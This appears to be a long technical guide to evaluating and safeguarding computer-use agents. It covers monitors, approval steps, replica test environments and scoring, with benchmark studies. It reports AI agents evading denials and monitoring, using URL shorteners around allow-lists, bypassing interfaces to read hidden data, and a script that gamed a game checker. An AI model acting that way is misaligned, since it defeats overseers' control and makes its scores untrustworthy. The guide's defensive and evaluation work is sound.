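A list of allowed destinations suits a job with four known systems. It would be a poor fit for open research, where the useful page may be anywhere, and it doesn't prevent misuse of a listed site. For example, a Medicare statistics portal could reasonably be listed for research on medical spending, but an agent could still misuse it. For research, it makes more sense to let the agent read widely but submit forms only on approved sites. Claude's use of URL shorteners also suggests that the harness should check a request's final address as well as its first.

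Logs alone do not prevent harm, and the two incidents went undiscovered for 54 and 72 days. Logs can help prevent harm if a monitor checks actions as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks it before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has deployed monitors that also read the model's reasoning. But in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so a monitor should give more weight to what the agent does than to its explanations.

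Every such check sometimes stops legitimate work, and longer jobs are more likely to be interrupted. If a monitor stops 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 4% of jobs with four actions and 26% of jobs with thirty. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be asked to review the action, but in the API the task stops. If that happens after the agent has changed the portal but before it has written to the café, the job is left half-finished, so a developer who adds a monitor also needs the ledger and restart procedure.

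Denying an action helps only if the agent accepts the denial. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, Astra never tried to get around a denial by automatic review, even when OpenAI had made the review easy to evade and the task could not be completed otherwise. Sol tried in 0.29% of cases on what appears to be the same test. These results are encouraging, but the harness should still block every route to a denied action. If a tool call is refused, for example, the harness should also prevent the agent from taking the same action through the screen.

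### Do people read what they approve?

The usual objection to approval steps is that people stop reading the requests. Someone who has confirmed fifty correct date changes will probably confirm the next one without looking. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but people who approve nearly every request come to expect that they will approve the next one.

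The objection is a good argument against asking a colleague to approve every change. Suppose the agent moves 100 deliveries in a day, with four changes each, and eight of the 400 changes are wrong. At 15 seconds per request, the colleague spends 100 minutes on approvals. If they actually read only one request in four, they will catch about two errors. Now suppose code compares each change with the order and the café's request, lets the matching ones through, and flags 20 changes that include six of the eight errors. The colleague can spend a full minute on each flagged change, finish in 20 minutes and catch all six.

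These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many errors the filter catches. If it flagged only one of the eight errors, the colleague would do better to skim all 400. A company has to test the filter before relying on it. The most dependable rules use facts that code can check, such as a new address, a fee or a recipient who has never written before. Limiting what an agent can reach can also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic found in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and network addresses, cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

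The request should give the colleague enough detail to check the action quickly against the email, such as "Move delivery from Thursday 10 to Tuesday 15 December, fee £20" rather than "Approve update to order?" The harness should fill in those details from the action it is about to send. If the model writes the summary, a mistaken or hijacked agent may describe the change it was supposed to make instead of the one it is making. Approval should apply only to that exact action, so that the agent cannot get consent for one date and then save another.

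Agents also need a rule for what to do when a user doesn't reply. According to OpenAI, Astra continues on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. In the café example, the agent could safely look up free days while it waits, but it should not accept the £20 fee just because nobody objected.

A company can test whether its staff read approval requests by occasionally inserting a wrong one that the harness will never carry out. If staff approve most of these, the approval step adds delay without much protection, and the company should take the permission away from the agent until it has a check that works.

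## Building a test environment that resembles software you do not own

Before an agent reschedules real deliveries, the company needs to test it on practice ones. The supplier's portal is a bad place to do this because a successful test would change the date of a real delivery. A copy of the portal is safe and easy to reset, but an agent that does well on the copy may still fail on the original. The tester has to decide which parts of the real portal the copy can leave out.

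### Live site, replica or recording

A live environment is the real site, with its current content, users and defences. A replica environment is a self-hosted imitation, built so that tests can be repeated. Testers can also save the pages a person visited while doing the task, then check what an agent would do on each page.

| | Live portal | Replica | Recorded pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Complete, including bot checks and slow servers | Whatever the builder noticed and copied | Real pages, but only the ones somebody visited |
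| Repeatability | Poor, because stock, layout and other customers' orders change | Good, because every run can start from the same data | Complete, because the pages never change |
| Access to hidden state | What the account can see | The whole database | None, because no working application lies behind the pages |
| Safety | A wrong click can move a real delivery | A reset removes every mistake | The agent cannot change anything |
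| Upkeep | Someone must find and repair expired tasks | Someone must copy each redesign | Someone must record the pages again |

Recorded pages are the most limited kind of test environment. Mind2Web, an early benchmark of this kind, has 2,350 tasks from 137 websites. It scores an agent's predicted actions against a recorded demonstration (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *ClawBench*, 2026), so it doesn't test whether the agent can finish a task. If the person in the recording found the café's order through a menu and the agent uses the search box, the test has no next page to show. Recordings are still an easy way to check single steps, such as finding the date field.

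*WebForge* (2026) describes a trilemma between realism, reproducibility and scalability, and finds no benchmark that achieves all three. A company with one supplier has an easier problem because it needs to imitate only four systems.

### How a live test goes out of date

Drift is a change in the software that alters a test nobody has edited. It can make a task impossible. If the supplier stops delivering to the café's district on Tuesdays, an agent that fails to book a Tuesday delivery has made no mistake. *WebForge* cites an earlier project, WebCanvas, in which 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. Drift can also change the right answer. A test that expects a £20 rebooking fee will fail a correct agent once the fee rises to £25.

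In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They saved what agents had produced for 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a studio flat to rent, and scored the same output three times. Part of the scoring compares the agent's claims with the current version of the web pages it cited. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Because the output had not changed, the researchers attribute the decline to changes on the web. When they ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and scored each run promptly, they found no systematic decline. Testers should therefore score live runs soon after they finish, because late scoring makes the runs look worse than they were.

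EverydayBench handles drift by fixing the success criteria, but not the answer, before a run. In the rental task, the agent can recommend one to three flats of its choice. For each flat, the monthly cost must add up and stay under the limit, and the listing page must support the rent and the move-in date. If a cited page no longer opens, the scorer marks the claim as unverified instead of false. The same approach would help with the delivery, because a test that requires "the first free Tuesday" stays valid for longer than one that requires 15 December.

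Testers can repair the same tasks differently, and their choices can change an agent's score by more than the difference between two agents. WebVoyager is a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites that its creators have not actively maintained. One team left out 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult, according to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026). Another made tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original required five. An agent that solves 500 of the 643 tasks scores 78%, but it would score 85% if the tester dropped 55 of the tasks it failed.

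Several newer projects have set routines for upkeep:

- *RMSWeb* (2026) moves the dates in flight and hotel tasks into the future and tests all its models within the same period.
- *PersonaTrail* (2026) first replays recorded runs on the live site, which requires no calls to a model. If fewer than three replays reach the expected final page, a capable model attempts a version of the task that names the target explicitly. The project tries to repair tasks that fail both checks.
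- *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its authors to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals. They publish each change as a new version and archive the old ones, so that earlier results stay interpretable.

Controlled tests need upkeep too. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a review that found issues in about a third of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Some tasks had changed over time because they depended on outside packages, APIs or websites. Others had faulty environments, or instructions that did not match the checks.

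### Blocking the final request on a live site

EverydayBench's agents produce recommendations, plans and files. Moving a delivery means changing a record on someone else's server, which is harder to test live. ClawBench does this for 153 tasks on 144 real websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications, by blocking the request that would complete the task:

1. A person does the task and identifies the final request, including its address, its type and the data it must carry.
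2. During the agent's run, a browser extension and a monitoring program watch the outgoing traffic. Everything else goes through as usual, so the agent has to deal with the site's real pages, logins and bot checks.
3. When the agent sends the final request, the software saves a copy and blocks the original before it reaches the site.

When people did all 153 tasks in a trial, the extension blocked every final request without blocking any ordinary navigation. Zhang and colleagues save video, screenshots, network traffic, browser actions and the agent's messages from each run, along with a person's run of the same task, so that a reviewer can still see what the agent faced if the site later changes. But nobody can repeat the run under the same conditions, and the cost of live runs limited how many repeats the researchers could do.

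The method works only if a single request makes all the irreversible changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude tasks with a chain of such changes, as well as tasks that need a code from someone's phone or a real payment that they cannot safely intercept. The café's task involves four changes, so it would not qualify as a whole. The company could test the portal step this way, but the test would end when the agent clicks Save, so it would not show whether the supplier accepts the date or what the agent does if the page hangs.

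### An office on 31 imitation websites

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, shows how much work it takes to build a convincing replica. It contains 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Most require more than one application. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using a PDF guide, receipts in an inbox, bank charges and an earlier report.

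The 31 websites imitate real services under different names, such as MailHub for Gmail and CloudCRM for Salesforce. The different names avoid trademark and phishing problems and reduce the risk that an agent closes a tab and then opens the real Gmail by mistake. A few programs that anyone can host, such as GitLab, run under their own names.

The data has to be as convincing as the pages. Each task belongs to a fictional user whose names, dates, amounts and past messages agree across all the sources, except where the task includes a deliberate contradiction. Without that consistency, an agent could reasonably distrust a record that the tester meant to be correct.

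Ten of the tasks change during the run. In one, the agent is processing purchase orders when a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Six tasks test whether the agent asks for missing information. A language model plays the user and can answer only from facts the testers gave it.

The developers then test each task by having a coding agent write tests for the scoring program, two people complete the task independently, and several strong agents attempt it. The developers look for shortcuts that earn undeserved credit and for correct work that loses points. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the program checks only the stops, a driving route could pass.

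OSWorld 2.0 deliberately leaves out redesigns and bot blocks, and new messages arrive only where a task's author planned them. An agent may also be able to access a replica in ways the real service would not allow. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that across 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. An agent might, for example, read a page's internal data through the browser instead of using the page's controls. A real bank would keep more of that data on its own servers. The developers also warn that agents may learn to exploit quirks of the self-hosted sites over time.

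### Forty-seven simulated business apps

Testing an agent that works through APIs doesn't require imitation pages. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates 47 business applications with about 500 API endpoints, the addresses to which programs send particular kinds of request. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting such applications. They based the tasks on the kinds of workflow that Zapier's customers want to automate, but used models to write them and invented all the data.

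The agent has two tools. One searches the API documentation by keyword and returns the five best matches, so the agent has to find out which endpoints it needs. The other sends a request, which a program checks against a formal description of each application's data before reading or changing a local database. The simulation copies required fields, common error codes and pagination, the practice of returning long lists one page at a time. An agent that reads only the first page can miss the record it needs.

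Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example of how a short request can be made difficult. The agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team.

- The customer database holds three deals with nearly the same name.
- The spreadsheets contain old and new rows. Only the newest ones give the right exchange rate, which makes the €120,000 deal worth $156,000, and the right customer tier.
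- The rule for choosing the team is in an email, which the agent has to find.
- The rule requires a further notice if the customer has an urgent support case. There is one, but it is filed under the parent company.

Three of the task's six checks require a correct change, and the other three forbid emails to the wrong teams. Without those last three, an agent could pass by emailing everybody. The prompt deliberately mentions the policy, because otherwise an agent that followed it would be obeying an email it had found in an inbox, which is the behavior that prompt injection attacks rely on.

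To test whether the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans gave models a hint sheet with the right endpoints and clues about the parameters, but not the parameter values. Even small models then scored around 80–100%. This is good evidence that the simulated applications work, but weaker evidence that an agent without hints could always tell what the task requires.

Tasks in the benchmark were also made harder when models completed them too easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 97% of a separate set of simple tasks but 1.5% of the benchmark's tasks. Scores on the benchmark are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often an agent fails at a typical office job.

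AutomationBench has no logins or screens, and the agent cannot ask anyone a question. It simulates errors with codes in the 400s, such as refusals, but not timeouts that leave the agent unsure whether a request went through. For the delivery job, the company would have to add those timeouts itself.

### Repeating a successful run blindly

If a replica always starts in the same state, an agent may be able to pass a task by repeating a fixed series of actions without looking at the screen. A tester can check for this by recording the clicks and keystrokes of a successful run, resetting the environment, and replaying them to see whether they pass again.

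In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta used a script of about one megabyte to replay successful agent runs. The runs were by Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and by Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks.

| Tasks completed (%) | Original model | Blind replay |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | 32.7 | 41.5 |
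| DigiWorld | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The script can score higher than the model it copies because it needs only one recorded success per task. In an environment that responds identically every time, replaying a successful run always succeeds. If the tester records k independent runs of each task, the script's expected score is the model's pass@k. For a model that completes each task 80% of the time, three recorded runs per task produce a script that scores about 99%.

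None of this shows that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised OSWorld. But a high score on a fixed test could come partly from memory, for example if a model's training data included runs of the same tasks. That memory would not help on the supplier's portal, where the café's order may be third in the list today and ninth tomorrow.

### Changing the data, the look and the starting screen

D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to defeat such replays. It consists of 15 Android apps, including a bank, a shop and a flight-booking service, with 387 task templates. One template is to send money to someone, and the tester can vary the amount and the person. The tester can also independently change the app's data, its visual theme and the screen on which the agent starts. Each app has about ten versions of each of these three settings, which gives more than 3.2 million configurations in total.

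There are too many configurations for people to inspect each one, so programs remove the faulty ones before any agent runs. The programs check that the people and items in a task exist in the app's data, that the task is possible (for example, that the account holds enough money for a transfer), and that it is not already complete at the start.

The design follows five principles that the researchers call PRISM:

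- **Privileged verification:** the tester checks the app's internal data, not a screenshot.
- **Realistic environments:** the apps look and work like real ones.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** each starting state makes the task possible, consistent and not yet done.
- **Sandboxed execution:** the environment depends on nothing outside and resets fully.
- **Multifactorial variability:** several features change independently.

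Blind replay succeeded on DigiWorld only in simple navigation tasks, such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place. Variation also affected agents that could see the screen. When matched runs differed in one factor, such as the theme, success rates shifted by an average of 9 to 21 percentage points in either direction, depending on the model and the factor. No single factor accounted for most of the instability, so a test that changes only the colours would miss much of it.

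### How much a DigiWorld score can prove

Variation makes the score itself harder to interpret. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true success rate in 95 of 100 repeated studies. The most common formula, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n the number of runs. If an agent succeeds in three out of three runs, this gives 100% plus or minus nothing. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which has

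centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

with z = 1.96. For three successes in three runs, it extends from 44% to 100%, which is a fairer account of what three runs can establish. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, with three runs per configuration, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time.

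For a score over the whole benchmark, the researchers use a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results many times and measures how much the average moves. What it redraws makes a large difference:

| What the bootstrap redraws | How often the 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and task templates | 95% |

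Redrawing only the runs assumes that the chosen tasks and starting states are the only possible ones. In DigiWorld, agents nearly always failed on about 68% of configurations and nearly always succeeded on the rest, so repeating one configuration many times reveals little about the others. The company would learn more from 60 runs on 60 different deliveries than from 20 runs on each of three.

Even the full method never resamples the apps, because the researchers chose those 15 deliberately. The interval therefore covers new tasks and data in the same apps, but not apps outside that set, such as the supplier's portal. DigiWorld also includes only phone apps, all of which are imitations.

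### Rebuilding a closed application from recordings

A company usually has no access to its supplier's code, but its staff can record their screens. Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Screen2Bench*, published a tool in December that turns one to ten such recordings into a working imitation with tasks and checks. It runs on Claude Code and divides the work among several agents:

1. A program extracts a picture of each new screen and reads the text on it.
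2. Builder agents write the imitation from these pictures and the exact text. Separate critic agents compare the result with the recording and send back corrections.
3. A program clicks through the imitation to check that every recorded screen is reachable, and that a reset restores the starting data.
4. Other agents write tasks, each with a "golden path", a sequence of actions that completes it.
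5. The tool replays the golden path, which must pass. It then tries deliberately wrong runs, such as doing nothing, entering an incorrect value or reversing a decision, which must all fail.

The last step catches checks that are too lenient. If a program checks only that the order has a new date, an agent that enters 22 December instead of 15 December will pass.

Maheshwari and colleagues compared the tool with Claude Code alone on three healthcare administration applications, using the same recordings and time limits. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, 37 of the 40 tasks made with the tool worked properly, as did 6 of the 46 made without it. The tool's checks covered every value entered along the golden paths, while those from Claude Code alone covered 63% to 82%, depending on the application. The tool's imitations also matched the recordings more closely, although none of its builds had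 confirmed all of its own completion criteria when it stopped.

The three applications were simulations with invented patients, so the experiment did not test the tool on commercial software. None of the experiment's seven measures compares an agent's results on the imitation with its results on the original. A recording contains only what somebody did on the screen, so if no employee recorded what the portal does when Tuesday is fully booked, the imitation will either lack that behaviour or include a guess at it.

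### A test plan for the delivery job

The company can combine these methods, using a replica for most runs and the real portal for a few careful ones.

1. **Record the real work.** Staff record several date changes on the portal, including a refused date, an expired login and an order that has already shipped. Before anyone uses the recordings, they remove customers' details.
2. **Build the four systems.** The replica needs a portal, a customer database, a calendar and an inbox, with order numbers, names and dates that agree. It should have its own web addresses and no route to the real systems, so that a stray click cannot reach a customer.
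3. **Add the difficult cases.** The table below lists six, with the result that the tester should find in the data afterwards.
4. **Test the test.** A person completes each case. The tester then checks that doing nothing, choosing the wrong date and changing the wrong café's order all fail.
5. **Vary each case.** Ten sets of customers and dates, three page layouts and three starting screens turn six cases into 540 configurations. The tester runs a random sample and removes any that are impossible.
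6. **Replay a success blindly.** In a new configuration, the replay should fail. If it often passes, the variations are too small.

| Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Tuesday is free | The portal, customer record and calendar show Tuesday, and the café has one confirmation |
| Tuesday is full | All dates are unchanged, and the agent has asked how to proceed |
| Save hangs, but the change has gone through | One rebooking and one fee, and the other systems match |
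| The café writes during the run to ask for Wednesday | Everything shows Wednesday, including the last email to the café |
| Another café has a similar name and an order on the same day | The other café's order is unchanged |
| The login expires before the agent presses Save | Either the change is complete, or a colleague knows that it is not |

To check how well the replica predicts the agent's performance on the real portal, the company needs some tasks that it can run on both. With the supplier's permission, it could use a test account or a dummy order. Otherwise, the agent can find real orders, fill in the new date and stop before clicking Save. If it gets that far in 95% of runs on the replica and 80% on the portal, the replica is probably missing something, such as slow pages, a bot check or a more cluttered order list. A colleague should then approve each of the first real changes.

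After that, the company has to keep the replica up to date. If the supplier allows it, a short script can open an order on the portal each morning and check that the date field and the Save button are still where the agent expects them. When the check fails, someone should look at the portal before the agent resumes work there. If the supplier has changed the page, the company updates the replica, gives it a new version number and tests the agent again, because the earlier score came from a replica of the old page.

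## Scoring a run and checking the verdict

When a test run ends, the tester has to decide whether the agent moved the café's delivery. The agent's closing message is not enough evidence. The tester can instead check the data the run left behind, compare the agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, or have a model or a person review the run. All three methods work on a replica, but on the supplier's real portal the tester has less evidence to use for each.

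| Method | What it can use on the supplier's portal | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Only the data that the company's account displays | Rejects a correct result in an unexpected form, or misses a bad step that left no trace |
| Reference path | The harness's own log of actions | Rejects other valid routes, or passes the right clicks when the server refused the change |
| Model judge | Screenshots, page text and the agent's messages | Accepts a claim or a plausible screen as proof |
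| Human review | The same, plus a phone call to the supplier | Misses a detail in a long run |

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence by what each kind can support. A log can show that the agent pressed Save, and a later screenshot can show that the page displayed the new date. To find out whether the change lasted, the tester has to read the stored data or, on the real portal, open the order again from a separate login.

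A reference path is usually too strict for a verdict, but it is useful for checking rules about order, such as a rule that the supplier must accept the new date before the agent writes to the café. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) instead scores each step by whether it advances a subgoal, so the agent doesn't have to follow one fixed route.

### A check for the café's delivery

On the replica, the tester copies the data of all four systems before the run and again afterwards. Every difference should then be a required change or a harmless one, such as a new login time. For the case in which Tuesday is free:

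| | Result in the data | How much the company can check on the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The café's order shows 15 December | Open the order again from another login |
| Required | The customer record shows 15 December | Read the record |
| Required | The calendar has one entry for the delivery, on 15 December | Read the calendar |
| Required | The café has one new email, which confirms 15 December | Read the sent folder |
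| Forbidden | A change to another order | Only the company's own orders are visible |
| Forbidden | A new address, item or payment method on the café's order | Visible if the order page shows them |
| Forbidden | A second rebooking fee | Perhaps visible only on the next invoice |
| Forbidden | An email to anyone else | Read the sent folder |
| Forbidden | Any other change to customer records or the calendar | Hard to separate from colleagues' edits without a change history |

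The run passes if all four required results are present and none of the forbidden ones are. Ordinary code can check everything except the wording of the email, since a phrase like "see you next Tuesday" may be a good confirmation. A model judge can check the wording, and it only has to decide whether the email is a confirmation.

### Binary completion and partial score

*OSWORLD 2.0* divides each task into an average of 27.25 checkpoints and checks the final state against all of them, regardless of the order in which the agent met them. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints met, and binary completion requires a partial score of exactly 1.00. When the benchmark was released, the best agent tested averaged a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

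The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each attempt five deliveries, and the tester gives equal weight to the four required changes. Agent C always updates the customer record, updates the calendar and emails the café, but never gets the portal to save the date. Agent D makes all four changes for three deliveries but stops before making any for the other two.

| | Checkpoints met | Partial score | Binary completion |
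|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0% |
| Agent D | 12 of 20 | 60% | 60% |

Agent C has the higher partial score, but the company would have been better off without it, because all five of its deliveries still come on Thursday and five cafés have an email that says Tuesday.

As with the four parts of the delivery, small error rates compound. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints would complete only 44% of tasks. On OSWorld 2.0's expense claim, one agent submitted the form after 493 steps but scored 0.76, because some allowance details were wrong and the attachments lacked a few images. That is real progress for an agent developer, but an accounts department might well send the claim back.

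A forbidden change should fail the run, and avoiding one shouldn't earn points. If the delivery check gave one point for each of its nine lines, an agent that did nothing would get five points. OSWorld 2.0 reports severe side effects separately from the task score. For example, one check looks for a planted password or key in files the agent has published. An agent could get full marks and still leak a key, so a buyer needs to see both results.

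Model judges determine 11.53% of OSWorld 2.0's total score and at most half of the score on any one task. They answer yes-or-no questions about the result, such as whether an edited image meets a stated requirement. On 20 tasks, four models agreed with human answers to 93.0% to 98.5% of these questions. The benchmark uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest agreement. If a task had five such questions and errors were independent, this judge would get at least one wrong about 7% of the time.

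### Correct runs that count as failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models from different companies reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid solution rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
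|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (imitation websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business forms and records) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent listed the correct five books, but the text comparison rejected its answer. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. Dong and colleagues call the restaurant task broken, which is fair when the aim is to compare models. A company should still count it as a failure, because the real web also has CAPTCHAs.

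Suppose a benchmark reports a success rate of 60%, and the audit's rates apply to the other 40%. Out of 100 tasks:

- Valid solutions make up 10.7% of the 40 failures, or 4.3 tasks, which become successes.
- Broken tasks make up 4.7% of the 40, or 1.9 tasks, which drop out of the total.
- The corrected rate is (60 + 4.3) / (100 − 1.9), or about 65.5%.

This correction is rough. The 95% interval for rejected solutions runs from 6.7% to 16.6%, which alone could put the corrected result anywhere from about 64% to 68%. The reviewers also disagreed on the 104 runs they all labelled, where the share of verdicts marked wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people.

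The rates also do not apply to every agent. Strong and weak agents alike fail broken tasks, so these tasks make up a larger share of a strong agent's failures. If three of 100 tasks are broken, they account for 5% of failures for an agent that scores 40% and 30% for one that scores 90%.

The audit also covered only failures, so it doesn't estimate how many successes were false. In the example, if 9% of the 60 reported successes were false, the corrected rate would fall back to 60%. The audit is good evidence that benchmark scores contain sizeable errors, but it doesn't show that agents are better than their scores.

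### Failed runs that count as successes

An agent can satisfy a checker without doing the work as intended. An OSWorld 2.0 task based on Chrome's dinosaur game was meant to test whether agents can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting into the page a script that read the picture and pressed the keys.

The same could happen on the delivery replica. If the replica keeps its orders in the browser's storage, an agent could write 15 December there without using the calendar. The check would pass, but the same edit would not change the order on the real portal. The tester should keep the orders on a server that applies the supplier's rules, and search passing runs for scripts and edits to storage.

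Model judges produce false passes more often, because they work from what the run displays. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human verdicts on 140 web runs. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge reads the action history and a few relevant screenshots, but not the final answer. The paper's own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes its criteria before it sees the run, then looks for the best screenshots for each criterion and searches separately for side effects.

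The last column of the table applies a correction for imperfect tests, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is. If a judge passes a share a of failed runs and rejects a share b of good ones, then

true success rate = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

| Judge and its model | Failed runs it passed (a) | Good runs it rejected (b) | True rate behind a reported 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
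| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 16% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 87% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 62% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 73% |

Readers therefore can't infer the true success rate from a reported 50% until someone has measured how often the judge is wrong. Replacing WebVoyager's judge model with a stronger one sharply cut false passes but nearly doubled the share of good runs it rejected. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of transaction agents in real use, argues that evaluators should use the measured error rate to correct the reported score, not just report it alongside.

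The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, and these come from a small sample of runs by one small model, Fara-7B. On a second set of 106 runs, the same judges passed a larger share of the failed runs: 60% for WebVoyager with GPT-4o, 40% for WebJudge with o4-mini and 8% for the Universal Verifier. A company has to measure its judge's error rates on its own kind of task.

### Forbidden changes and confident agents

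The delivery job depends on a judge noticing a change that should not have happened. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 simulated airline and shop conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In one, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent politely cancelled it, and the judge passed the run.

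The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but its verdicts matched the end-state check on only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the runs that the check had failed. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still wrong, so running it again won't reveal its errors.

Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 runs. Im compared several ways of catching them:

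| Method | Forbidden changes it passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs it failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, full transcript | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript and policy | 0 | 40 |
| End-state check | 0 | 9 |
| Rule: should a change happen, and did one? | 0 | 2 |

The rule in the last row uses no model. It needs one fact about each request, which the company could record for real deliveries without access to the supplier's database. If Tuesday is full, no date should change, and the harness's log can usually show whether one did. But the rule does not check whether a change was correct. It missed 29 wrong decisions about changes, and in 25 of them the agent was supposed to make a change but got the content or the timing wrong. The rule works best as an alarm alongside a fuller check.

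Judges may also score an agent higher for sounding confident. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two agents with almost the same true success rate. Judges gave scores about 20 to 23 points too high to the agent that described its work more confidently.

Sun and colleagues therefore treat the agent's completion message as a claim to investigate. Their verifier can inspect the screen, files and databases after the run, and it counts a requirement as met only if an observation of the result supports it. When the evidence is inconclusive, it abstains. An ordinary judge using the same model wrongly passed 15.4% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 27.9% on OSWorld. The verifier cut those rates to 7.7% and 13.9%, but left about a fifth of the runs undecided. That is acceptable for the delivery job, because a colleague can check the undecided orders.

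### How far to trust human reviewers

Most of these studies use human judgment as the standard, but people also make mistakes. Im's two reviewers initially agreed in 84% of runs on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had followed the policy. A meeting to clarify the criteria raised agreement on policy to 74%. Runs are hard for anyone to score against vague instructions such as "follow company policy", so it helps to turn those instructions into lines like the ones in the delivery check.

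Reviewers also miss things in long runs. When Rosset and colleagues showed reviewers the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may simply have deferred to the software, but its reasoning included specific failures that they could check.

Missing evidence affects both model and human reviewers. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their two model reviewers found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. The harness should therefore save screenshots, tool replies and times for every run, including those that pass.

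A company should have two people independently review a random sample of passes as well as failures. They should see the saved data but not the agent's commentary. The sample of passes can't be tiny, because even if 30 audited passes contain no false ones, the Wilson interval for the share of false passes still extends to about 11%.

### What a score has to state

Two scores are comparable only if the tests behind them were the same in the ways that affect the result.

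| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Release of the tasks, environment and checker | OSWorld 2.0 publishes each correction as a new release, and its developers compare results only within one release |
| Changed or excluded tasks | Dropping tasks that the agent failed raises its score |
| Step limit | An agent may need more steps than the test allows; OSWorld 2.0's main results allow 500 |
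| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of OSWorld 2.0 when it could send several actions at once, and 13.9% when it could not |
| Reasoning effort | At its highest setting, Claude Opus 4.8 cost over $70 per OSWorld 2.0 task, which a buyer may not want to pay |
| Grader | GPT-5 scored 90.6% on WebVoyager's tasks according to the benchmark's own judge, and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier |
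| Number of runs per task | A single run may have been lucky |

The report should also give binary completion next to any partial score and explain how it counts runs the grader could not decide. Sun and colleagues count these runs as failures in their main accuracy figures. Leaving them out would make an agent look better or worse depending on which runs were unclear.

A usable report on the delivery agent might read: "The agent completed 51 of 60 deliveries (85%) on version 4 of the replica, with one run each, a limit of 100 steps and medium reasoning effort. It used harness version 2.3, and we excluded no tasks. Code checked the data, and a person read the emails. Two reviewers audited 30 passes and all nine failures. They found no false passes, but one of the failures was a correct run that the checker had rejected."

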